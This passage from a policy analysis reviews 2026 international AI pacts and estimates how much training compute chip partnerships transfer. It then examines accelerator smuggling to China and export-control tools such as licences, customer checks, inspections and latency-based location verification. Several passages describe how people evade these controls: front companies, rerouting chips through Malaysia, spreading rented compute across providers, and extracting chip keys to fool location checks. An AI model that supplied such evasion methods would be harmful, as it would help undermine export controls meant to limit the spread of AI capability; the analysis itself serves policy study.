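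The statement mentions testing only once, where the signatories say they want builders and startups to be able "to test, deploy, and scale" AI systems. Companies are free to test but have no duty to do so. The statement doesn't mention incident reporting. If anything, the signatories lean against limits, since they welcome both open and closed models and want more compute for everyone.

MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarises the statement as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulations. If that is right, the statement seems to conflict with the EU AI Act, which has some of the strictest rules on powerful models anywhere. The Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. It presumes that a model falls in this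 class if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in President Biden's order. Developers who break the rules risk fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover.

Lithuania is a good test of the conflict because it signed the statement and the Act applies there. Suppose the European Commission fined an American developer for failing to evaluate a model, and a US official complained that Lithuania had promised pro-growth regulation. Lithuania could reply that the Commission enforces these rules and that no member state can suspend them. It could add that the Act is also meant to support innovation, and requires member states to provide supervised "sandboxes" where firms can try out new systems. Lithuania would not have broken any part of the statement, which doesn't call for less regulation or mention strict rules.

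According to The Next Web, the State Department describes signing the statement as symbolic agreement on a "common purpose" and a "shared vision", which makes the statement weaker still. An EU member couldn't use such a text to escape an EU regulation.

The statement may have more effect on future laws. If a signatory proposed mandatory testing of frontier models, domestic opponents and American diplomats could quote the statement against it. The effect would be hard to measure, at least in Europe, because some governments wanted looser rules anyway. France and Germany asked for a delay to parts of the Act in November 2025, seven months before anyone signed the statement. The statement might matter more in countries that have no rules for powerful models and are trying to attract data centres.

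### The San Francisco Declaration

The San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity, signed on 15 November 2026, has more content than the earlier two texts. According to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), which is based on the State Department's release, the ten signatories agreed on what they want to protect and proposed working groups to protect it.

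They defined sensitive technologies to include goods, software, materials, components, knowledge and manufacturing capabilities whose theft or illicit transfer could give hostile actors a military or intelligence advantage, or undue economic leverage. They defined critical infrastructure to include ports, energy networks, communications and the digital platforms that coordinate them.

The five proposed groups would cover:

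- policy frameworks that favour innovation
- adoption of AI in important industries
- cooperation on the supply chain
- "safe harbours" and hubs for supply chain security
- security and resilience

The State Department refers to AI in this text as "Super Intelligence", or SI, but the harms it lists are familiar ones from trade and espionage, such as theft, disruption, hostile control and data exposure. None is something a superintelligent system might do by itself. The text appears to contain no promise to test models, report incidents or limit AI development, and the policy group seems more likely to argue for fewer rules than for more.

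The security group could still make a useful safety commitment by agreeing on a minimum standard for protecting the weights of frontier models, the numbers that training produces and that are needed to run a model. Weights appear to fit the definition because they are software whose theft could give a hostile state a military advantage. Protecting them matters for safety because whoever steals a model is not bound by the rules its developer followed. The signatories include the country with most of the world's leading developers, as well as the UAE, Qatar and India, which hope to host large data centres. A common standard would probably have its greatest effect in those data centres.

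For now the groups are only proposals. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) reports that the text creates no tariffs, trade bans or treaty obligations, and that any measures will depend on later decisions. Bureaucracy Times found it unclear how governments would carry out the commitments or how anyone could evaluate the results.

The signatories didn't name China in the declaration, but Indian coverage, including Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026), presented it as part of the competition with Beijing. So did China's official science newspaper, Science and Technology Daily, whose *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) accused the ten governments of building an "exclusive small circle" in the name of security.

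### China's organisation and the draft American letter

Twenty-nine countries signed an agreement in Shanghai in July 2026 to establish China's own body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Its stated aim is to make AI beneficial, safe and fair through international cooperation, according to *US AI take-sides push risks tech split* (Qi and Yin, 2026), an article in the Chinese party newspaper Global Times. China also promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminars over five years.

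China has advertised benefits similar to Washington's: training, technology and a smaller gap between rich and poor countries. The main difference is that the word "safe" makes WAICO sound more relevant to safety coordination than Pax Silica. President Xi Jinping has promoted China's open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, as an alternative for countries that can't afford American ones. But Beijing is considering restricting foreign access to some of its leading models, according to The Times of Central Asia. A small country that relied on either superpower's promise of access would run much the same risk of losing it.

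Reuters reported on 14 August that the US State Department had drafted a letter warning the 35 signatories of the June statement that Washington would exclude them from its coalition if they also joined China's framework (Deccan Chronicle's *US to Tell Partners They Must Pick Sides in AI Race* (2026)). The draft doesn't name China, but it describes signing the Declaration as a commitment that a country can't combine with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". A US official told Reuters that the message was "you can't have it both ways".

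The draft was undated, and Reuters couldn't determine when the department would send it or whether the wording would change. The department declined to comment on what it called purportedly leaked documents. There has been no public sign since then that Washington has sent the letter.

The Declaration has no clause on membership of other groups and no procedure for expelling a signatory, so excluding a country would be a political decision. That country would lose invitations, a share in joint projects and a promise that others would try to give it access. The threat of exclusion matters mainly because the United States also decides on export licences for advanced chips, which it could refuse whether or not the country had signed anything.

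Kazakhstan prompted the alarm. Deputy Prime Minister Zhaslan Madiyev signed both the Declaration and the June statement in Washington on 25 June, and weeks later Kazakhstan became a founding member of WAICO. The United States has good reason to want Kazakhstan on its side, because Kazakhstan has large reserves of minerals that chipmakers need and China has used its dominance in minerals to retaliate in trade disputes. In return, Kazakhstan hopes for data centres, access to computing resources, training programmes and trusted AI models, according to its government's *Kazakhstan Joins the Pax Silica Initiative*.

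Most accounts treat Kazakhstan as the only country in both groups, including a map that the American-funded broadcaster RFE/RL (2026) published in September, though some also list Singapore as a member of WAICO. Kazakhstan seems to have kept both memberships. *Kazakhstan Turns Its Dual AI Partnerships Into Regional Security Agenda* (Kemelova, 2026), a column dated 9 November, still described the two partnerships as the basis for a regional security agenda. Kazakhstan didn't sign the San Francisco Declaration, but neither did any other party that joined in June, so its absence is poor evidence of a punishment.

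Beijing replied mainly through state media. Li Yong of the China Society for WTO Studies told Global Times that Washington was drawing a "digital curtain" and might create two separate sets of AI standards. Hu Qimu, another Chinese expert, expected higher supply chain costs. Both have an obvious interest in the argument, since China is better off if countries can join everything than if they must choose.

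Li's point about standards still matters for safety. If each bloc tested models by its own methods, neither would have much reason to believe the other's results. Countries on good terms with both blocs, perhaps including Vietnam, could help each trust the other's results, but a letter like the one in the draft would leave fewer such countries.

### The Paris Call

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security is much closer to a safety agreement. Its signatories use "commit" where the Pax Silica members use "seek" and "intend". Governments and companies signed it on 9 November 2026, six days before the San Francisco Declaration. The full text is in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

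Some of its promises are specific enough for a company to break. Developers of frontier models commit to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to build mechanisms that can shut down a model within their control, including during training and internal use. A developer would be in clear breach if it had no way to halt a training run or if it hid a danger it had found.

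The commitment to outside testing is weaker. Developers will support evaluation by independent experts "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a company could refuse an evaluator and still argue that it had complied. The signatories commit in general terms to share information and give early warning about incidents, but they agree only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". They set no limits on how capable a model may be or how much compute a developer may use.

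Governments also committed to offer confidential channels for whistleblowers. All the signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. It will be easy to check in about a year whether the repository exists.

The Call has no budget, inspectorate or deadlines. The French safety group CeSIA complained that it lacks any means of enforcement (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*). That criticism is fair, but it also applies to all three Pax Silica texts, and the developers who signed the Call at least made promises that outsiders might one day be able to check.

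The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands), ten companies and four civil society groups as signatories, and remains open to new endorsements. The Dutch government's list, published a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain but omits the Japanese company Sakana AI.

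The wording also varies. In the Dutch version and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories want quick results in transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification. The Canadian version omits verification, which matters because verification is the part of a safety agreement that chip tracking could help with.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but the United States and China did not. The companies can keep their promises on disclosure and shutdown without the US government's help. But they also promised to comply with "rigorous safety standards", which national authorities would have to set and oversee. The EU can do that under the AI Act for models sold in Europe. For models that American companies train and use only at home, the US government would have to do it.

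### Where the memberships overlap

The table covers the leading chip suppliers, the two superpowers and the other countries that matter most here. It counts the San Francisco Declaration separately because far fewer states have signed it.

| | Pax Silica Declaration | San Francisco Declaration | Paris Call | WAICO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Japan | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
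| Britain | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| South Korea | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| India | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Singapore | Yes | Yes | No | Accounts differ |
| Netherlands | Yes, since June 2026 | No | Yes | No |
| Germany | Yes, since June 2026 | No | No | No |
| Kazakhstan | Yes, since June 2026 | No | No | Yes |
| France | Only through the EU | No | Yes | No |
| Lithuania | Only through the EU | No | No | No |
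| Canada | Guest in December 2025 | No | Yes | No |
| Taiwan | Guest; endorsed the principles | No | No | No |
| Vietnam | No | No | No | Unclear |
| China | No | No | No | Yes |

The San Francisco Declaration has ten signatories and the Paris Call has nine, but only Japan and Britain signed both. The Netherlands signed the Call and the original Pax Silica Declaration. So joining an American chip pact doesn't stop a government from making safety promises, and there is no report that Washington objected when these three did. The Paris Call doesn't mention supply chains, so it seems unlikely to duplicate Pax Silica, though the draft letter's phrase about "duplicative initiatives" could in theory cover it.

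The absence of the other eight San Francisco signatories, the United States aside, from the Call doesn't show that they oppose safety rules. The Call was less than a month old in early December, and its first signatories were mostly governments that took part in a meeting in Paris. South Korea's absence may mean little, since it hosted the 2024 Seoul summit, where leading developers signed the Frontier Safety Commitments. Taiwan could hardly sign as a state alongside governments that don't recognise it.

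Japan and the Netherlands, two of the four strongest chip suppliers, have signed promises on testing and incident reporting. Both also belong to the group in which the United States discusses chips with its partners. They could raise the Paris commitments there, but neither appears to have done so yet.

The chip pacts overlap much more with the international network of government institutes that test AI. Six of the ten San Francisco signatories belong to it: the United States, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Britain. If the proposed working group on security wanted a standard for protecting or testing models, most of the participating governments would already employ people who could write one.

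## How to estimate whether a chip partnership spreads AI capability

Pax Silica promises access to AI technology, and how much that matters for safety depends on how much capability each deal transfers. One partnership may bring a country enough processors to train a powerful model, while another brings a factory that makes nothing useful for AI. Ministers announce both kinds of deal in similar terms.

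### What a partnership can move

A chip partnership can transfer accelerators, chipmaking knowledge, access to models and cloud services, and goods that are later re-exported to a third country. Each needs a separate estimate, because a deal can provide a lot of one and none of the others.

Accelerators are the easiest to count. They differ greatly in speed, so researchers count them in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s (a 2022 accelerator) that would perform as many operations per second. Epoch AI keeps open databases of chip sales, chip imports by country and the specifications of more than 180 accelerators, and updated all three in November 2026. The Federal Reserve (2026) has a monthly series of worldwide AI-related imports, which helps show whether one country's purchases are growing unusually fast.

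For countries missing from these databases, customs records are the next best source. OEC's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* (2026) uses code 854231 for processors and code 847180 for servers. The world imported $304 billion of processors and $35 billion of servers in 2023. The processor code also covers chips for phones and cars, so the server figure is usually the better guide.

A chip can be located in one country, owned by a company in another and used by a developer in a third. Epoch AI's data on chip owners do not cover where companies put their chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their compute from cloud providers, so a count of the chips a country's companies own could miss a leading developer. A count of the chips located in a country may include computing power that local firms never use.

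Knowledge of how to make chips moves with engineers and licences. An estimate should therefore cover which processes are licensed and their generation, how many engineers are trained on them, and whether a local firm could run the plant if its foreign partner left. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the AI supply chain into 137 positions and separates those linked to a country's firms from those on its territory. Vietnam's firms have one position but its territory hosts four, including assembly and testing, so the country gains trained staff more than control. Switzerland's firms have nine positions and its territory hosts one.

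Chipmaking knowledge takes a long time to turn into computing power. China has more of it than most middle powers could gain from any partnership, yet Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* projects that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. That share could fall to about 1% by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory.

Access to models and cloud services leaves the least public evidence. An assessor would want to know how much computing power local firms can rent, which models they can use, and whether they can download the weights or only query the models on someone else's server. Nobody publishes cloud use by customer nationality. The nearest substitute is Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* (2026), which counts, by the main developer's country, models trained with more than 10²³ operations. That threshold is low,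 since such a training run costs only hundreds of thousands of dollars.

Comparing the chips a country imported with those inspectors find in its data centres can help show whether it passed some on. Comparing the exports it recorded with the imports its trading partner recorded can also help. The UN's Comtrade database has both countries' records for most trade.

### Japan's Noetra project

Noetra is a model developer funded by 44 Japanese companies, with Sony, SoftBank, NEC and Honda at its core. In July 2026, Noetra and Nvidia announced a data centre for training models that control robots and other machines. According to NVIDIA (2026), the site will have 27,500 Rubin processors and draw 140 megawatts, and Noetra will share its models' weights with Japanese developers. Japan's economy ministry supports the project through a programme worth ¥1 trillion in total, with ¥387.3 billion in the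 first year, according to IDC (2026), a market research firm.

The compute available for a training run is the product of the number of chips, each chip's theoretical speed in operations per second, the length of the run in seconds, and the utilisation, which is the share of that speed the chips achieve.

1. Noetra plans 27,500 chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and Japan unveil world's first national AI infrastructure* gives 382 racks, and each rack holds 72 processors, which comes to the same number.
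2. IDC puts the site's theoretical speed in 8-bit arithmetic at 30 times or more that of ABCI 3.0, a Japanese public supercomputer with 6,128 of Nvidia's older H200 chips. An H200 performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ such operations a second, so Noetra would reach at least 3.6 × 10²⁰, or about 1.3 × 10¹⁶ per Rubin.
3. Ninety days are about 7.8 million seconds.
4. Chips spend much of a training run waiting for data from memory or from one another, and some fail. A utilisation of 35% is a reasonable assumption.

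The result is 27,500 × (1.3 × 10¹⁶) × (7.8 × 10⁶) × 0.35, or about 10²⁷ operations.

That is a hundred times the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵, which Noetra could pass in less than a day.

The comparison with the frontier is less certain because developers rarely publish figures for their largest runs. Epoch AI estimated that training xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. If training compute for leading models has kept doubling every six months, the largest runs in December 2026 use about 3.5 × 10²⁷. A 90-day run on the whole Noetra site would use more than a quarter of that, about as much as the largest runs used at the start of 2026.

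Noetra's figure could be off by a factor of two or three. Utilisation of 20% would give about 6 × 10²⁶ operations, and 50% about 1.4 × 10²⁷. Training in 16-bit arithmetic, which is more precise but slower, would at least halve the result. Developers also keep many of their chips for experiments, so few would use a whole site for one run. But if algorithms improve as fast as Ball estimates, in a year developers will need only about a fifth as much compute for the same capability. Noetra could then match today's frontier models, provided its engineers know the methods.

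The same arithmetic works when a partnership announces only megawatts or money. Noetra's 140 megawatts work out to about 5 kilowatts per processor, including cooling and networks, so a 100-megawatt site could hold roughly 20,000 Rubins. An announced sum can be divided by about $17,700 per H100 equivalent, the price implied by a $2.5 billion batch of Nvidia servers that Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts at about 141,000 H100 equivalents.

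If half of the $200 million for FPT's project in Vietnam is spent on servers, it would buy about 5,600 H100 equivalents, enough for a 90-day training run of 3 × 10²⁵ operations. That run could produce a model above the European threshold, though it would use less than 1% of the compute of a frontier run.

### A plant for mature chips

A plant that makes mature chips gives a very different result. A plant the size of the one in Dresden processes 40,000 wafers a month, or 480,000 a year. If each wafer yields 2,000 microcontrollers for cars, and each microcontroller performs 300 million operations a second, a year's output can perform about 2.9 × 10¹⁷ operations a second in total, about the same as 22 Rubin processors.

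Even that overstates the plant's contribution to training compute, which is zero. Its microcontrollers have very little memory and no fast link to other chips, and the year's output would end up in millions of separate cars, so nobody could train a model on it.

American rules also make it harder for such a plant to move on to AI chips. They presume that an advanced logic chip from a designer the US government hasn't approved is a data-centre chip that needs a licence. Since November 2026, factories and packaging companies have had fewer ways to show otherwise, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This matters for Vietnam and Malaysia, where foreign companies do a lot of packaging.

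### Where the world's AI compute is

Epoch AI uses customs records and China's own production to estimate where AI chips ended up. Since 2022, 72% of AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, leaving about 18% for all other countries. Other ways of counting give somewhat different shares.

| What the figure counts | United States | China | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where AI compute went, 2022 to 2026 | 72% | About 10% | About 18% |
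| Who owned AI compute at the end of 2025 | At least 71% | Just over 5% | At most 24% |
| Where the 500 largest AI supercomputers are, July 2026 | About 75% | 15% | About 10% |

The American ownership figure is a minimum because it covers only Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Their combined share was 63% in early 2024 and has risen since. The Chinese ownership figure leaves out smuggled chips. The supercomputer shares come from the scientific panel that advises the UN. Lists of supercomputers are probably the weakest of these sources, since many owners don't disclose theirs. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covered only 10–20% of the world's total.

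By these measures, a project like Noetra is large for a middle power but small by world standards. It would have about 180,000 H100 equivalents. Epoch AI's figures imply a world stock of roughly 22 million at the end of 2025, so Noetra would have been 0.8% of it. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* puts growth in the world's capacity at about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, the same site would be about 0.25% of the stock by the end of 2026, and a country would have to more than triple its compute every year to keep its share.

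A country can have chips without training leading models on them. Poleg sorts Epoch AI's database of notable models by country and finds that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated compute used to train frontier models. The 18% in other countries must therefore go mostly to smaller models or to running models that someone else trained. American cloud companies also own some of it.

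### Accelerators that went on to China

Smugglers have moved many restricted accelerators into China, often through Southeast Asia. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100 equivalents had reached China this way by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is roughly a third of China's total AI compute and more than three and a half times what Noetra plans.

Epoch AI estimated the figure in two ways. On the export side, it listed indictments and press investigations, adjusted for false or exaggerated allegations, and scaled up for undetected cases. It assumed that investigators detect about a quarter of the trade, with a range of 10% to 80%. This gave a median of about 530,000. On the Chinese side, it multiplied the number of dealers by the chips each sells in a year and added an allowance for buyers who avoid dealers, which gave about 700,000.

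The agreement between the two estimates is less reassuring than it looks, because some cases appear in both. The method for counting dealers also follows an earlier study by the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, which estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 alone. Two cases account for nearly 90% of the 282,000 H100 equivalents on the export-side list.

The larger case concerns Supermicro, an American server maker. US prosecutors accuse several of its employees of sending $2.5 billion of Nvidia servers to a front company that passed them on to China. The indictment specifically alleges delivery to China for only $510 million of them, in April and May 2025.

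The other case is Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Bloomberg reported that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 may not have gone to China, and Epoch AI's range for the number that did starts at zero. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit trade, found that Megaspeed's owners may have ties to China.

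Trade records add some independent evidence that chips were smuggled to China through Malaysia. Juniewicz reports in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The $3.2 billion gap would buy about 180,000 H100 equivalents at $17,700 each, as many as Noetra plans. Customs records can also differ for innocent reasons, such as when one country records where goods were made and the other records the last port, but a sixfold difference in one product is hard to explain that way.

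C4ADS identified 50 shipments of restricted chips, worth $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. Their value is about 0.4% of the gap in the Malaysian figures. C4ADS says its count almost certainly understates the trade because it includes only chips that the documents name. The count is evidence that some chips are rerouted through Vietnam, but it does not show how many.

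Chinese companies can also use chips without importing them. In March 2025, Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of training data, planning to train models on Nvidia servers there and take the models home, according to a Wall Street Journal report described by Fortune (2025). Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send these chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary anywhere in the world, according to guidance from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), but renting them was generally legal. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate excludes rented compute, so it understates the computing power Chinese developers get from abroad.

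Malaysia has tightened its rules, mostly under American pressure. In March 2025 its trade minister said Washington wanted it to track every shipment of Nvidia chips into the country, and the government set up a task force (Fortune, 2025). Later that year Malaysia began requiring permits to ship American AI chips onward. On 15 October 2026 customs officers at Kuala Lumpur airport seized 30 servers declared as electrical components (Fortune, *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips*, 2026). Officials have not named the chips, the buyer or the destination (Popular AI, *Malaysia seized $12 million in AI servers*, 2026). If each server held eight accelerators, as is common, the officers seized 240 chips.

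Singapore has mainly used fraud law. In February 2025, its prosecutors charged three men with misleading suppliers about who would use a shipment of servers. The government said the servers had gone on to Malaysia.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States. It also restored the licence requirement for country group D:1, so buyers in Vietnam need a licence while the country stays in that group. Singapore was reviewing the rule when it came out. On 1 December Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament that his officials could hardly enforce the controls without knowing who the customers were, and asked Washington for their names,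 according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). So a country can evidently import billions of dollars of accelerators without its government knowing who has them.

The rule also covers rented compute. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will give companies headquartered in China, or in other countries under an American arms embargo, more than 12 million units of total processing performance. That measure multiplies a chip's trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 scores about 15,800 (MUFG, *The AI Weekly*, 2026), so the limit equals about 760 H200s or 115 Rubins. A Chinese company using just under this limit for 90 days, at 35% utilisation, could perform about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, which is 40% of the European threshold and about a thousandth of a frontier run. The limit therefore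 seems low enough to stop Chinese firms from training frontier models at a single foreign site, if data centres report their customers honestly.

Chinese buyers may also have less reason to pay smugglers for chips they can get legally. In January 2026, the Commerce Department's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) replaced the presumption of refusal for H200 sales to China with case-by-case review. More compute would still reach China, but through a route that governments can see.

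### The dispute over wider access

Those who want to limit diffusion argue that each new holder of compute makes an agreement harder. By Epoch AI's figures, a deal between Washington and Beijing alone would cover about 82% of AI compute by location. Two governments need one arrangement to check each other, but seven would need 21 for each to check all the others. A common inspectorate would reduce that to seven, but all seven governments would have to accept it, and any of them could later withdraw.

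An agreement would need to include only the countries that could train a model above its limit, not every country with some chips, which is why the estimate for each deal is worth making. Under a limit of 10²⁵ operations, Japan and probably Vietnam would have to be parties. Under a limit of 10²⁷, Vietnam would not have to be a party, and Japan would be close to the limit. Neither the Dresden plant nor Lithuania's laser memorandum would add a party at any limit.

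More compute in more places also creates more opportunities for misuse. The Commerce Department cited weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation among its reasons for the November rule. Thieves can also target data centres that hold copies of frontier models, and they need to breach only the least secure one.

Leicht's *The Awareness Gap* describes three things that could happen to middle powers left without compute. China could offer to build their infrastructure and tie them to its technology. They could lose jobs to AI without having the tax revenue to support displaced workers, which might lead to political unrest. Or they could try to slow AI down by restricting ASML's exports, regulating heavily or, in the worst case, sabotaging data centres.

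Leicht counts slowing AI down as a danger, but people who want limits on frontier AI may not. A middle power with little stake in the AI boom would have more reason to use its place in the supply chain for safety than one with large data centres, which would lose money by doing so. This weakens the hope that chip deals will give countries both leverage and the will to use it. Leicht's scenario is still a poor way to get safety rules, because a desperate government would be more likely to lash out than to negotiate an inspection regime.

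A stake in AI could also make governments more willing to sign an agreement. They ranked capacity-building above safety in the 2026 UN consultations, so a proposal that offered poorer countries only limits would probably persuade few of them. Leicht thinks better-informed middle powers would make larger concessions for access because they would understand its value.

Wider access helps with defence as well. Strong models can help banks, hospitals and power companies find flaws in their own software, which makes them harder to attack, and attackers will probably get such models anyway. Governments that can run models themselves can test them without relying on the developer's word. Both arguments support access to models and a modest number of chips. Testing a finished model takes a tiny fraction of the compute used to train it, so a country doesn't need anything on the scale of Noetra to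 run a good testing institute.

Open-weight models weaken the case for restricting chips because they spread regardless of US hardware controls. China already promotes its own abroad, and Noetra will add more for Japanese firms. The United States also dropped its attempt to control weights when the November rule removed the export classification for them that was part of the AI Diffusion Rule. Refusing a country chips today will therefore not keep it from using models somewhat behind the frontier, but it can still affect how many copies the country runs at once and whether anyone there can train a frontier model. The supply of open weights may not last, however, because Beijing plans to restrict some of its best models.

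Most of the benefits of diffusion thus come from using models, while large training clusters cause most of the problems for an agreement. A partnership could in principle provide plenty of cloud access and few clusters. But rented access can end overnight, as foreign users of Anthropic's newest models found in June 2026. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario for Europe's AI future, argues that foreign governments will hesitate to cut off a continent that owns a meaningful share of the world's compute. As long as governments believe that, many of them will want their own clusters, even if this increases the number of parties an agreement needs.

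## How safety conditions can be attached to chip deals

A government can end rented access to AI overnight, but an exported chip keeps working for years. A supplier that wants safety promises in return for chips therefore has to obtain them before delivery and needs some way to check afterwards that they are kept. Policy analysts call this exchange conditionality. The United States has used or considered six main tools for it. Nearly all the conditions it has set aim to keep chips and models out of Chinese hands, and few concern whether an AI system is safe.

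### Licence terms

Negotiators can start with the export licence because it already exists. The exporter names the buyer, the site and the purpose. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export control office, can then approve the sale with conditions, such as a ban on resale or regular reports on where the chips are. If the buyer breaks a condition, BIS can refuse the next licence or blacklist the buyer.

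The threat to withhold future sales is fairly strong for accelerators. Belfield (2024) argues in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that stockpiling them makes little sense because each generation is out of date within a few years, so a buyer who wants to stay competitive has to keep buying new ones.

Licences fail when their scope is unclear. On 31 May 2026 BIS confirmed that its licence requirement covers the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. According to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), Chinese firms may have bought Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licences for the previous 18 months, though Trump administration officials disputed whether there had been a gap in the rules.

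Governments can also give up licence rules in trade negotiations. In September 2025 BIS extended its blacklist to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms. The United States suspended the change that November as part of a trade truce with China, and BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension until 10 January 2027. A safety condition that exists only in American licensing policy could disappear in the same way.

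### Security standards and customer checks

A licence can set standards for guards, network security and staff vetting at the data centre that receives the chips. The research organisation RAND has defined five security levels for AI developers. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no company met level 3, which should stop criminal gangs and dishonest employees, and that only the highest levels would protect a model against a hostile state.

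Independent auditors can check most of this, but only as it stands on the day they visit, and a country new to large data centres may have few auditors. Good security also solves only part of the safety problem, since a very secure data centre can still be used to train a dangerous model.

In a customer check, a cloud company establishes who is renting its chips, who owns that customer and how much computing power it wants. The American rule of November 2026 on remote access makes these checks more important, because its limit on compute for Chinese companies works only if data centres know their customers.

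Two details of that rule would be useful in a safety agreement. According to Morrison Foerster, the limit applies to all data centres that share work as a single network, so an operator can't avoid it by splitting a cluster between two buildings. The rule also covers changes of use after the chips arrive, such as an operator taking on Chinese customers. Operators already above the limit have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

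Customers can still hide behind front companies or spread their work among unconnected providers. Ten providers just under the limit of about 760 H200s could supply one customer with about 7,600. The customer could hardly combine these chips into a single large training run, but they would be plenty for running models or experiments. The cloud company is usually the only party that sees what its customers do, and it earns money from them, so a regulator would need access to its records.

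### Inspections and location checks

Inspectors can visit a data centre and check a random sample of serial numbers from the sales records against the chips in the racks. If 5% of the chips have gone missing, a sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one missing chip, because 0.95⁵⁹ is about 0.05. If only 1% are missing, a sample of 59 finds one less than half the time, and inspectors would need to check about 300 to have a 95% chance.

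Inspections have to be a surprise. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that the American bill on chip tracking provides for "periodic" inspections, which need not be random, and that a company with enough warning could remove incriminating equipment before the auditors arrive. It could also fill the empty racks with borrowed servers, though their serial numbers would reveal the swap.

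BIS already makes such visits, but it has few people to do them. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security counted one BIS export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) also questions whether BIS has enough staff to enforce the November rule.

Location verification would need far fewer people. A trusted server sends a message to the chip, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server measures how long the reply takes. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so each millisecond of the round trip allows for at most 100 kilometres of distance. A chip in Kuala Lumpur could answer a server in Singapore, about 300 kilometres away, in a little over 3 milliseconds. A chip in Hong Kong, about 2,600 kilometres from the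 server, would need at least 26 milliseconds, and software could not shorten that time.

A smuggler could take the secret key out of the chip and put it in a device near the server, which is difficult but perhaps not impossible. Even without tampering, a chip in southern China could reply to a server in Hanoi within 3 milliseconds, because Hanoi is less than 200 kilometres from China. Real networks add delays that make the estimate rougher.

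The industry disagrees about how practical tracking is. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chipmakers, called the proposed tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, who cosponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't confirm his account. Nvidia sells a tool, Fleet Intelligence, that lets customers monitor chips in several data centres and could show which country the chips are in.

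### The chip bills in Congress

The tracking requirements come from the Chip Security Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026. The chairman, Brian Mast, wanted confidence that exported chips "don't end up in the hands of the Chinese military" (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). The *Chip Security Act* (2025), as first introduced, also offered a benefit in return, since better tracking could allow more flexible controls and larger, faster shipments to partner countries.

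In June Representative Bill Huizenga proposed a version as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Under Huizenga (2026), *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, the Commerce Department would choose among methods that include on-site audits, statements by American companies that keep control of their chips, and location checks using timed messages. The department could also keep a record of where each exported chip is and who uses it. The text doesn't direct the department to require a "kill switch" to disable chips remotely, or any physical change to the hardware.

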